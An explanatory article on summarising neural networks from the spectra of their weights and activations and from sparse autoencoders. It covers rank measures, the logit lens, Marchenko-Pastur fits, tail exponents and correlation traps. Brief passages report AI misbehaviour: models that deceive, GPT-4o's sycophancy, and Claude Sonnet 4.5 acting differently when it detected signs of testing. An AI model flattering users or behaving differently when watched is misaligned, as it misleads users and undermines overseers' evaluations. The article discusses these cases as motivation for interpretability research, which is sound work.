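# Summarising neural networks from the spectra of their weights and activations and from sparse features

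## What a top-down summary of a network is

Top-down interpretability describes a neural network through large-scale patterns in its weights and activations, without reconstructing its step-by-step computation. Two families of methods work this way. One examines the spectrum (the eigenvalues or singular values) of a matrix of weights or activations. The other trains a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, to rebuild the network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers use these summaries to judge how well a network has trained, guess what a component contributes, find differences between two versions of a model, and list which dictionary entries are active on a given text. Every such summary discards most of the information about the network, so readers need to know how it was computed and what information it cannot contain.

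The term "top-down" has a second meaning in the same literature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for work that starts by guessing which algorithm a model implements and then looks for that algorithm inside the model. This is a method for finding mechanisms and has little to do with spectra.

### Weights, activations and circuits

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed whatever the input. When a language model processes text, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Activations exist only for a particular input, so a summary of them depends on the text chosen.

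Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a transformer layer as two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which every later layer takes its input. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum of the starting vector and everything that the layers have added:

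$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

All components add their outputs to one shared space, so an analyst can compare a direction that a matrix in layer 5 produces with the directions that matter at the output, without examining anything in between. A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of the vector. Analysts prefer directions to single entries, or neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Skipping the intermediate steps makes a top-down summary quick but also risky.

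A circuit is a bottom-up description of a network, a traced set of parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, two attention heads (parallel units inside attention modules) let a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B it predicts C. To establish a circuit, a researcher names the parts, states what passes between them, and then disables or swaps parts to check that the behaviour changes as predicted.

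A list of singular values does not record which component feeds which, or what the nonlinear functions between the matrices do to the signal. It also doesn't show whether the network uses a given pattern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a network represents from the information its later computation uses, and they point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. Without a further test, a top-down summary can show at most what the network represents.

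### A 2-by-2 matrix taken apart

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of triples, each made of an input direction, a gain and an output direction, ordered by gain. A small matrix shows all of it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Feed in the vector (1, 1) and out comes (3, 3), the same direction at three times the length. Feed in (1, −1) and out comes (−1, 1), unchanged in length and reversed. The two inputs are perpendicular, and any other input is a mixture of them, so these two facts describe the matrix completely. The singular values are the gains, 3 and 1. With every direction scaled to length one, the decomposition reads:

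$$W = 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Keeping only the triple with gain 3 gives a matrix with 1.5 in every position. This summary preserves nine tenths of the original matrix's total squared size, but it sends any input along (1, −1) to zero, whereas the original preserves that input's length.

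For activations the usual object is the covariance matrix. An analyst runs the network on many tokens, subtracts the average activation, and averages the product of every pair of entries. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are directions along which the activations vary without correlation to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Suppose the inputs to W have two uncorrelated entries with variance 1. The outputs then have this covariance:

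$$WW^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the output covariance are 9 and 1, the squares of the weight matrix's singular values. This relation depends on the inputs. If the input variance along (1, −1) is nine times that along (1, 1), the same weights give an output variance of 9 in both directions, and the spectrum is flat. An activation spectrum therefore combines the gains, which are all that a weight spectrum gives, with the variance of the inputs.

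### Three counts that disagree

The ordinary rank of W is 2, and would still be 2 if the smaller gain were 0.0001. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposes a real-valued measure of how many directions a matrix uses. Dividing each singular value of W by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of these shares is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, 1.75. Two equal singular values would give exactly 2.

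Two other common counts use squared singular values, which gives the large ones more weight. Stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, giving (9 + 1)/9 = 1.11. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that it is called stable because a small change to the matrix barely changes it, which is not true of ordinary rank. The participation ratio of the squared values divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares, giving 10²/(81 + 1) = 1.22.

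The disagreement between these measures grows when a matrix has one strong direction and many weak ones, though it seems minor for a 2-by-2 matrix. The last column below gives the same measures for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1.

| Measure | Formula, for singular values s | Values 3 and 1 | One 10, a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero s | 2 | 101 |
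| Effective rank | exp of the entropy of s / Σs | 1.75 | 89.2 |
| Participation ratio of the squares | (Σs²)² / Σs⁴ | 1.22 | 3.96 |
| Stable rank | Σs² / (largest s)² | 1.11 | 2.00 |

The effective rank of 89 and the stable rank of 2 are both correct. Effective rank reflects the weak directions because there are so many of them, while stable rank depends on how strong the largest direction is relative to the rest. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the general rule for covariance spectra that the entropy measure and the participation ratio often move in the same direction but can differ in size when the tail is heavy.

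Measures with the same name can also have different formulas. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) defines effective rank on eigenvalues rather than singular values, which gives 1.38 for eigenvalues 9 and 1. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes stable rank by squaring the covariance eigenvalues, which amounts to squaring the gains twice and gives 1.01 for the same eigenvalues. Papers that report an effective dimension should include the formula, and readers should check that the formulas match before comparing figures across papers.

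### Reading a direction as words

Singular vectors are lists of numbers that a person cannot read. The logit lens turns such a list into tokens. The last step of a language model multiplies the final residual stream by an output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, to give each token a score. The logit lens multiplies a vector from elsewhere in the network by the same matrix and sorts the tokens by score.

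A toy vocabulary has three tokens, with output rows (2, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "the" and (1, −1) for "dog". The direction (1, 1), which W amplifies most, has a dot product of 3 with the row for "Paris", 1 with the row for "the" and 0 with the row for "dog". An analyst would report that the strongest output of W promotes "Paris".

Barez and colleagues name two weaknesses of the method. It assumes that a vector from the middle of the network already has the form that the output layer expects, and it may not. It also shows only what someone can recover from the vector, not whether the network uses that information. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but because it is trained to match the model's final output, the correction may hide the intermediate steps. The lens also returns a ranked list of tokens for any direction, even a random one, so a list whose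 tokens seem to share a theme means little until someone has compared it with a control, a case built so that no signal should be there.

### The case for starting from above

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components, countless weak nonlinear connections, and behaviour that appears only at scale. Scientists who study such systems begin with higher-level properties. For example, meteorologists do not track molecules, and few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron.

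They also argue that if a paragraph could capture an advanced model, the model would not need to be so large. Its weights fill terabytes, whereas researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. They add that models often keep their overall behaviour after whole layers are removed, and take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts is more informative than any part alone. Their last piece of evidence is the track record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components these researchers had identified performed worse once the format of the task changed slightly.

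Much of this is persuasive as a warning about the effort involved, but it is weaker as support for any particular summary. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds and adjusts directions for chosen concepts such as honesty, and they offer no evidence about eigenvalues. Their objection that compressed explanations lose the rare cases where risks tend to arise also applies to top-down summaries, since a single exponent fitted to a matrix of sixteen million entries compresses far more than any circuit diagram does. The resilience that lets a network tolerate missing layers also makes removal tests hard to interpret at every level. Hu and colleagues describe later components partly compensating for disabled attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input.

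Weight spectra have the further advantage that they can be computed without training data, test data or running the model. Activation spectra and sparse autoencoders both require running the model on chosen text. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, point out that most measures of model quality need data. These measures can take too much compute on a massive training set, and may be impossible to compute if the developer has not released the training set. With weight spectra, an outsider can do the whole analysis from a downloaded file, and can compare models from companies that disclose nothing about their training. Whether the resulting numbers predict quality needs separate evidence.

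### The case for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing partly against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had published *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) a month earlier. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", an examination that is highly likely to expose a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive. He argues that studying a model's outward behaviour cannot achieve this, because a deceptive model's outward behaviour is misleading.

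That point counts against relying on outputs, but it does not by itself favour circuits over summaries, since a spectrum also comes from inside the model. In discussing the MRI metaphor, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a real MRI is a top-down instrument, because it shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

A top-down list of active features doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In Amodei's stronger evidence, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activates an internal feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. The list would show Dallas, Texas and Austin whether the model used Texas to reach Austin or had memorised the answer and merely activated the Texas feature as well.

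*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for taking networks apart, which is that they may not solve problems the way people do. A small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A search for digit-carrying would have found nothing. This is a problem for methods that start from a list of human concepts, such as representation engineering. Spectra avoid the problem because computing them requires no such list, though the analyst still has to interpret the resulting directions.

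They object more directly to the SVD. A decomposition of this type cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so the matrix W above could never yield a third. Many researchers believe that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by keeping only a few active at once, a hypothesis known as superposition. If they are right, singular vectors must often blend several concepts, and getting a clean token list from one of them would be luck. Sharkey and colleagues report that such methods are no longer the main ones used in mechanistic work on language models.

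Much of the disagreement is about what to assume. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions of the mechanists: networks encode internal variables as features, layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt the last assumption. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than biological systems, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. But he concedes that he cannot point to a success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through training and prompt design. As far as the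 public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

The drawbacks that the sceptics complain of are real. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. They also describe a case in which researchers did not need to know the mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. Without knowing how the model detected a test, researchers found a direction that suppressed its awareness of being tested, applied it, and observed how the model then behaved. The direction was valuable as evidence because they used it to intervene on the model.

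### Sparse autoencoders on both sides

Sparse autoencoders do not fit neatly into either category. Researchers adopted them because the SVD can find no more directions than the activation has dimensions, while an autoencoder's dictionary can hold many more entries, called latents. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. The autoencoder was meant for the first step. Amodei tells the history in the same order, from neurons that mix several concepts to more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then to circuits that connect features.

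Most people who use a sparse autoencoder don't go on to study circuits. They run a text through it and report the labels of the active latents, or they compare two models by how strongly each latent activates on the same prompts. Used this way, a sparse autoencoder gives a top-down summary, even though it came out of mechanistic research. Sharkey and colleagues explain that finding latents doesn't automatically reveal circuits, because latents are directions in activation space and so describe what goes into and comes out of a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself.

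Sparse autoencoders are used both as a foundation for circuits and as an index to a body of text, so a verdict on one use may not apply to the other. Hendrycks and Hiscott count them among the failures of mechanistic interpretability, citing Google DeepMind's decision to give them lower priority. But the two uses need separate tests, because a sparse autoencoder can work poorly as a foundation for circuits and still be a useful index, or fail at both.

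### What a user may want to know

Someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know whether it was trained well may have only the weights. They would naturally study the spectrum of each weight matrix, summarising it as one number per layer to compare with other layers or other models. Because this number is computed without any data, it cannot be used to predict how well the model will do on a particular task.

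To find what a matrix writes into the residual stream, the analyst needs its output directions as well as its gains. Applying the logit lens to the directions with the largest gains produces lists of tokens. These lists are guesses about what each direction does, which the analyst checks by removing the direction and seeing how the output changes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on narrower data. To see what it changed, the user needs both versions of the model. The user can subtract the old weights from the new and take the SVD of the resulting matrix, or run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations or latents. The results of the second method depend on which prompts the user chooses. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the user can't tell much about danger from a list of differences without a list from a harmless fine-tune to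 compare it with.

Finally, a user may ask what is active on a particular set of data, such as a month of conversations or the transcripts of a safety test. The weights alone are not enough to answer this. The covariance spectrum shows how many directions the activations spread over, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder provide candidate names for what is present. The results depend on the text, so a summary of this kind should always state which text was used.

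## Measuring the spectrum of a weight matrix

Computing a weight spectrum requires no input text, so two people who download the same model will get the same eigenvalues. They may still report different exponents, because reducing the eigenvalues to one number involves several choices. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) established the usual procedure, which is to choose a matrix, form its correlation matrix, compute the eigenvalues, compare them with those of a random matrix, and fit a curve to the largest. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that grew out of that work, automates these steps.

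### From a layer to a list of eigenvalues

The analyst normally takes the weights of one layer at a time. Call the longer side of the matrix N and the shorter side M. If the matrix is wider than it is tall, the analyst transposes it, which leaves the singular values unchanged. A convolutional layer in an image model stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, so the analyst first cuts the array into ordinary matrices, for example one for each position in the filter. The next step is to form the M by M correlation matrix:

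$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$$

Each entry of X is the dot product of two columns of W, divided by N, so off-diagonal entries for unrelated columns are close to zero. The M eigenvalues of X are the squared singular values of W, each divided by N, and software usually computes them from the singular values. Many papers call the histogram of these eigenvalues the empirical spectral density (ESD).

Martin and Mahoney include the factor 1/N in some formulas and omit it in others. Omitting it multiplies every eigenvalue by N, which scales the range expected of a random matrix by the same factor but doesn't change the tail exponent.

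### What a random matrix would give

Training starts from random weights, so a random matrix is the natural control. Suppose W has 4096 rows, 1024 columns and independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The eigenvalues of X then average 1 but spread out around it, because columns with only 4096 entries correlate slightly by chance, and these correlations add up along some directions and cancel along others.

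The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, describes this spread. For a large matrix with aspect ratio Q = N/M and entry variance σ², the eigenvalues lie between two sharp edges:

$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2$$

Between the edges their density is:

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{\lambda}$$

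Here Q is 4, so the random range, or bulk, runs from (1 − ½)² = 0.25 to (1 + ½)² = 2.25. In a finite matrix the largest eigenvalue varies a little around the upper edge, but Martin and Mahoney's formula gives a width of only about 0.008 for this variation. If the matrix has an eigenvalue of 3.4, it lies more than a hundred widths above the edge, and an analyst can safely call it a signal, meaning that the entries are not independent draws from one well-behaved distribution.

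The variance of the random part of a trained matrix is unknown, and both edges scale with it. The analyst can estimate it by shuffling all the entries of W at random and fitting the law to the result. Shuffling preserves the sum of the squared weights but destroys any pattern across rows and columns. The estimate is slightly too high because that sum includes the contribution of whatever the network has learned. Martin and Mahoney suggest shuffling at least 100 times and then subtracting a contribution for each outlying eigenvalue. They also describe choosing the upper edge first and calculating the variance from it.

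The choice of fit can change the number of outliers even when they look well separated. Martin and Mahoney show two defensible fits for one layer of a small image network. The fit that matches the visible edge but misses some of the density just below it leaves 9 outliers, while the fit that matches that density leaves 18. They consider how best to automate the choice an open problem, so an outlier count means little unless the fitted edge is reported with it.

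### Signals that stay inside the bulk

A matrix with no outliers may still contain learned structure. To see why, add one pattern to the random matrix, a single input direction, gain and output direction, and call the gain g. With σ² = 1, the largest eigenvalue is then:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{Q} + \frac{g^2}{N}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N}{g^2}\right) \quad\text{if } g > (NM)^{1/4}$$

If g is smaller than that, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, and in a large matrix its eigenvector contains almost no information about the pattern. This limit is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, and for the 4096 by 1024 matrix it is a gain of about 45. An eigenvalue of 3.4 corresponds to a gain of 91, and halving that gain would bring the eigenvalue back to the edge at 2.25.

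The random part alone gives every direction an average value of 1. The pattern adds g²/N along its own input direction, which is 0.5 at the threshold, for a total of 1.5. This total doesn't stand out, because chance correlations alone produce values up to 2.25. At a gain of 91 the total is about 3.0, but the eigenvalue reaches 3.4 because the top eigenvector also picks up random correlations that line up with the pattern. An outlier eigenvalue therefore overstates the strength of the pattern that produces it.

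A pattern at the threshold accounts for about 0.05% of the matrix's total squared size. The network could depend on several weaker patterns, none of which would produce an outlier. Martin and Mahoney likewise warn that a trained layer whose spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur law may still contain patterns the network depends on, since networks with such layers can still classify new images with some accuracy.

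### From random-like to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney sort weight spectra into five phases and one degenerate case. They treat each matrix as a random part plus a learned part, and the phases follow the learned part as it grows and becomes more complex. To produce the phases, they trained a small image classifier, MiniAlexNet, with different batch sizes. The batch size is the number of examples that training averages over for each weight update. The table gives the results for MiniAlexNet's first dense layer, pooled over ten runs at each batch size.

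| Phase | Shape of the spectrum | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | A bulk with a sharp edge and no outliers | Batch size 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of eigenvalues just past the edge | Batch size 100 |
| Bulk-plus-spikes | An intact bulk and a few eigenvalues far beyond it | Batch size 32 |
| Bulk-decay | An edge that blurs into a tail | Batch sizes between 32 and 2 |
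| Heavy-tailed | No clear edge, and a long tail | Batch size 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at or near zero | Extreme penalty on large weights |

Much of the classification was done by eye. At batch size 2, for example, the evidence was a change in the curvature of the histogram and extra eigenvalues that nearly filled the gap between bulk and spikes. The second dense layer showed only four of the five main phases. The phase names help describe a histogram, but neighbouring phases have no exact boundary.

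Larger trained models differ more clearly from the Marchenko-Pastur law. In LeNet5, a digit recogniser designed in the 1990s, the first dense layer has a bulk of eigenvalues that fits the law up to about 3.5, a few eigenvalues just above that, and distinct spikes reaching almost 25. The eigenvalues of the first dense layer in AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of deep learning, cover a similar range, but their density declines smoothly with no edge. Martin and Mahoney found no acceptable Marchenko-Pastur fit for AlexNet's second dense layer.

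A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum because a few of its entries are enormous or because entries of ordinary size are correlated. Martin and Mahoney use random matrices with a few enormous entries as a mathematical model for trained layers. But the weights in trained layers are mostly of ordinary size, and Martin and Mahoney attribute the tail to correlations among them. Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two causes, because it destroys correlations without changing the size of any entry.

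When N is greater than M, zero eigenvalues of X show rank collapse, because the lower edge for a random matrix is above zero. Martin and Mahoney write in one passage that the random law predicts zeros in this case, but that is true only of the larger matrix WWᵀ, which for the 4096 by 1024 example has at least 3072 zero eigenvalues whatever the weights are. They found a smallest singular value near zero in six of 24 dense layers from image models and in none of 82 layers from language models.

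### Fitting the tail exponent

A heavy tail has no edge to measure from, so the analyst describes it by how fast it falls. Under a power law, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α), where λ is the eigenvalue and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, the density falls to a quarter each time λ doubles, and if α is 4, it falls to a sixteenth. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, but not necessarily a better-trained layer.

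The usual estimate is by maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. Given a cut-off λ_min where the tail begins and n eigenvalues above it, the answer is:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

With a cut-off of 1 and eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79. They add up to 4.17, so alpha is 1 + 5/4.17, or about 2.2. The largest eigenvalue contributes over two fifths of the sum. Without it, alpha would be 2.7.

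Some papers use the Hill estimator, which is the same formula with the cut-off set at the (k+1)th largest eigenvalue, where the analyst chooses k. Both versions return a number for any list of eigenvalues, including those of a purely random matrix. Martin and Mahoney advise plotting the histogram on log-log axes before fitting, because a power law then appears as a straight line.

### Where the tail begins

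The main choice in the fit is the cut-off, λ_min. WeightWatcher tries many candidates and fits alpha to the eigenvalues above each one. Under the fitted power law, a fraction 1 − (λ/λ_min)^(1−α) of the tail lies at or below λ. In the example, the predicted fraction at λ = 2 is 0.56 and the observed fraction is 0.6. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the predicted and observed fractions anywhere along the tail, and WeightWatcher keeps the cut-off that minimises it.

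This rule may not give a clear choice of cut-off. In *SETOL*, a theoretical account of the same methods, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) plot the distance against the cut-off for a layer of the image classifier VGG19. The plot has two minima of nearly equal depth, one at a fit they consider good and the other at one they consider bad. They add that such near-ties are not uncommon. A small change in the weights could then move the chosen cut-off from one minimum to the other and so change alpha.

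How much alpha changes with the cut-off depends on the shape of the tail. For the five eigenvalues above, raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 changes alpha only from 2.20 to 2.33. Alpha changes much more if the eigenvalues follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. For a standard lognormal, alpha is 2.25 with the cut-off at the median, 2.90 with the cut-off one standard deviation higher on the logarithmic scale, and 3.68 with it two standard deviations higher.

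All three values would look typical for a trained layer, even though a lognormal distribution has no single exponent. Plotting alpha against the cut-off reveals the problem, because alpha levels off for a true power law but keeps rising for a lognormal.

### Short tails and bent tails

Raising the cut-off also leaves fewer eigenvalues to fit. The usual standard error of alpha is (α − 1)/√n, which for an alpha of 2.2 is 0.54 with five eigenvalues and 0.17 with fifty. This is a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent draws and the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent. A layer that feeds ten output classes has only ten eigenvalues, so Martin and Mahoney left such a layer of LeNet5 out of their analysis.

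The fitted alpha is still biased even with a thousand eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney tested the estimator on random matrices whose entries had known heavy tails, for which theory gives the correct exponent in the limit of infinite size. The fits followed the theory when the true alpha was below 2, differed from it substantially between 2 and 3, and were unreliable above 3. Martin and Mahoney put the usable range of fitted values at roughly 1.5 to 3.5. Martin and Hinrichs map the theoretical range of 2 to 3 onto fitted values from 2 to 6, and regard anything above 6 as uninformative. A fitted alpha of 5 therefore indicates a fairly light tail, but is not a precise measurement of the exponent.

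A tail can also follow a truncated power law, in which the density follows a power law at first and then drops exponentially. On logarithmic axes, this looks like a straight line that curves down at the far end. We should expect some drop like this because every finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue. Martin and Mahoney compared several candidate curves, including the lognormal and the exponential, on 32 dense layers from image models. The truncated power law fitted best on ten layers and the plain power law on the other 22.

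That comparison supports heavy tails in those layers, but it has to be repeated for each new model and may not distinguish the curves when the tail is short. Martin and Hinrichs mention a paper that found no power law in weight matrices, and they think this is probably because it did not estimate alpha and the cut-off together. That is plausible, but it would also mean that whether a power law is found can depend on the fitting method. A report of alpha should therefore give the cut-off, the number of eigenvalues above it, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the alternatives tried.

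### The shape of the matrix

The Marchenko-Pastur edges depend on the aspect ratio, so two layers can have different spectra even before training. With unit variance, the random bulk runs from 0 to 4 for a square matrix and from 0.31 to 2.08 for a 512 by 100 matrix. The narrower bulk looks like a steeper tail, so the estimator returns a larger alpha. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-trained 512 by 100 layer can look poorly trained because of its aspect ratio alone.

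As a control, they measured untrained networks. Every layer of such a network is equally untrained, so a fair measure should give every layer about the same value. On untrained ResNet-34 and VGG-19 image models, the standard method gave some layers a much higher alpha than others. The last layer's alpha also rose as they made the network wider. Anyone can repeat this check before interpreting a trained network by measuring a randomly initialised network with the same architecture.

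The proposed correction, FARMS, slides a window of fixed shape across each matrix to extract overlapping submatrices. It computes the eigenvalues of each submatrix, pools them, and fits one exponent to the pool. The fit therefore uses the same aspect ratio for every layer, and on the untrained networks the differences between layers almost disappeared.

The evidence from trained networks is less direct, because nobody knows the true alpha of a trained layer. Hu and colleagues tested whether methods that rely on alpha work better with the correction. One such method, TempBalance, sets each layer's learning rate from its alpha, and its users normally leave out layers with extreme shapes. Including those layers lowered the accuracy of VGG-19 from 74.19% to 73.22% with the uncorrected measurement, but did not lower it with the corrected one.

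Using a window means choosing its size. In another test, Hu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model, using alpha to decide how many to remove from each layer. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 96.0 without the correction. It fell to between 79 and 87 with windows of 2000 by 2000, depending on the number of submatrices, but windows of 500 by 500 gave between 88 and 99, which is little or no improvement.

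Small windows can hide learned patterns. If a pattern covers the whole matrix evenly, cutting out a submatrix reduces the pattern's gain faster than it lowers the detection threshold. The pattern with gain 91 in the 4096 by 1024 matrix has a gain of about 46 in a 1024 by 1024 window, where the threshold is 32, so it remains visible. In a 512 by 512 window, its gain and the threshold are both about 23, and in any smaller window it disappears into the bulk. A good test of any corrected alpha is therefore whether the ranking of layers stays the same when the window size changes.

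### A few outsized weights

The eigenvalue of 3.4 in the earlier example could have come from a pattern that shifts each of the four million weights up or down by 0.044, or from a single weight with a value of 91. A single large entry is also a pattern with one input direction and one output direction, so the same formula applies and the two cases cannot be told apart from the spectrum.

Shuffling the matrix's entries can distinguish an eigenvalue produced by a spread-out pattern from one produced by a single large weight. If the pattern's upward and downward shifts balance, shuffling breaks it up and its eigenvalue returns to the bulk. The single weight has the same size wherever it lands, so its eigenvalue stays at 3.4. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) calls an eigenvalue that stays outside the bulk after shuffling a correlation trap. WeightWatcher looks for traps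 by shuffling the matrix, fitting the Marchenko-Pastur law to the result, and flagging any eigenvalue well beyond the upper edge. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) adds an allowance for normal variation at the edge, and cites the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché result to justify treating eigenvalues beyond that allowance as real structure.

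The test can miss an outsized weight. In the 4096 by 1024 matrix, a lone weight has to exceed about 45 standard deviations before it produces an outlier. A trap can also appear without any outsized weights. If the average weight is 0.044 instead of zero, every entry contributes to one pattern with gain 91, and shuffling does not remove it. An analyst who finds a trap should check the largest weights and the mean before deciding what caused it.

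A trap distorts alpha because the estimator gives a lot of weight to the largest eigenvalue. In the five-eigenvalue example, replacing the 6 with 60 lowers alpha from 2.2 to 1.8. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* lists a poorer power-law fit as a possible symptom. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) notes that a smooth heavy tail can also take alpha below 2 with no isolated trap, so a low alpha alone does not distinguish the two.

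The definition of a trap also varies between papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify road crashes, counts an eigenvalue as a trap if it lies above the bulk edge by more than three standard deviations of the fitted tail. It applies this rule to the spectrum of the unshuffled matrix, so it can count an ordinary learned pattern that shuffling would have removed. Its trap counts are therefore not comparable with counts made after shuffling. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* describes some traps as benign, so a trap does not always indicate a fault.

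### Different spectra, same function

The last source of error is rescaling between layers. Many networks pass each hidden unit's value through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 10 therefore makes its output ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change exactly. The network still computes the same function, but the spectra of both weight matrices have changed.

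In the earlier 2 by 2 example, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), multiplying the first row by 10 changes the singular values from 3 and 1 to about 22.4 and 1.3, so the ratio between them rises from 3 to almost 17. Rescaling different units by different amounts can similarly reshape a whole spectrum and change alpha. Transformers allow similar changes, for instance inside an attention head, where one matrix produces the values that the head passes on and another takes them as input, so the second can undo a factor applied to any coordinate in the first.

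Multiplying an entire layer by one factor is less harmful, because every eigenvalue scales by the same proportion and alpha does not change. Measures that include the size of the eigenvalues do change, such as AlphaHat, which WeightWatcher computes as alpha times the base-10 logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. If a layer has an alpha of 2.2, making its weights ten times larger raises its AlphaHat by 4.4, even if the next layer cancels the change.

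Training reduces this freedom but does not remove it. For example, a penalty on squared weights favours versions of the network in which the weights into and out of each ReLU unit have equal total squared size. It is therefore safer to compare two models trained with the same recipe than to compare two from different developers, or one model before and after software has merged its scaling factors into neighbouring matrices. An analyst can measure how much alpha depends on scaling by rescaling some units, confirming that the outputs have not changed, and computing alpha again.

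## Judging training quality from weight spectra

Weight spectra became popular because of the claim that they have heavier tails in better-trained networks. A heavier tail means a smaller alpha, so of two comparable networks, the one with the smaller average alpha should do better on new data. This holds in some narrow comparisons but fails in many broad ones. If it held generally, an outsider could rank downloaded models without a test set.

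### From one small network to published models

The idea began with MiniAlexNet, the small image classifier whose spectrum became heavier-tailed as the batch size fell. Its accuracy on new images was higher when the exponents were smaller. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, then tested this relationship on more than 50 published classifiers from 15 architectures, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared models within a series, such as VGG or ResNet, whose members differ mainly in depth.

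Their score was AlphaHat, the average over layers of alpha times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. They needed the second factor because of a conflict with older learning theory, which expects networks with smaller weights to generalise better, whereas a smaller alpha often goes with larger weights. They resolved it with an approximate relation:

$$\alpha \log \lambda_{\max} \approx \log \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

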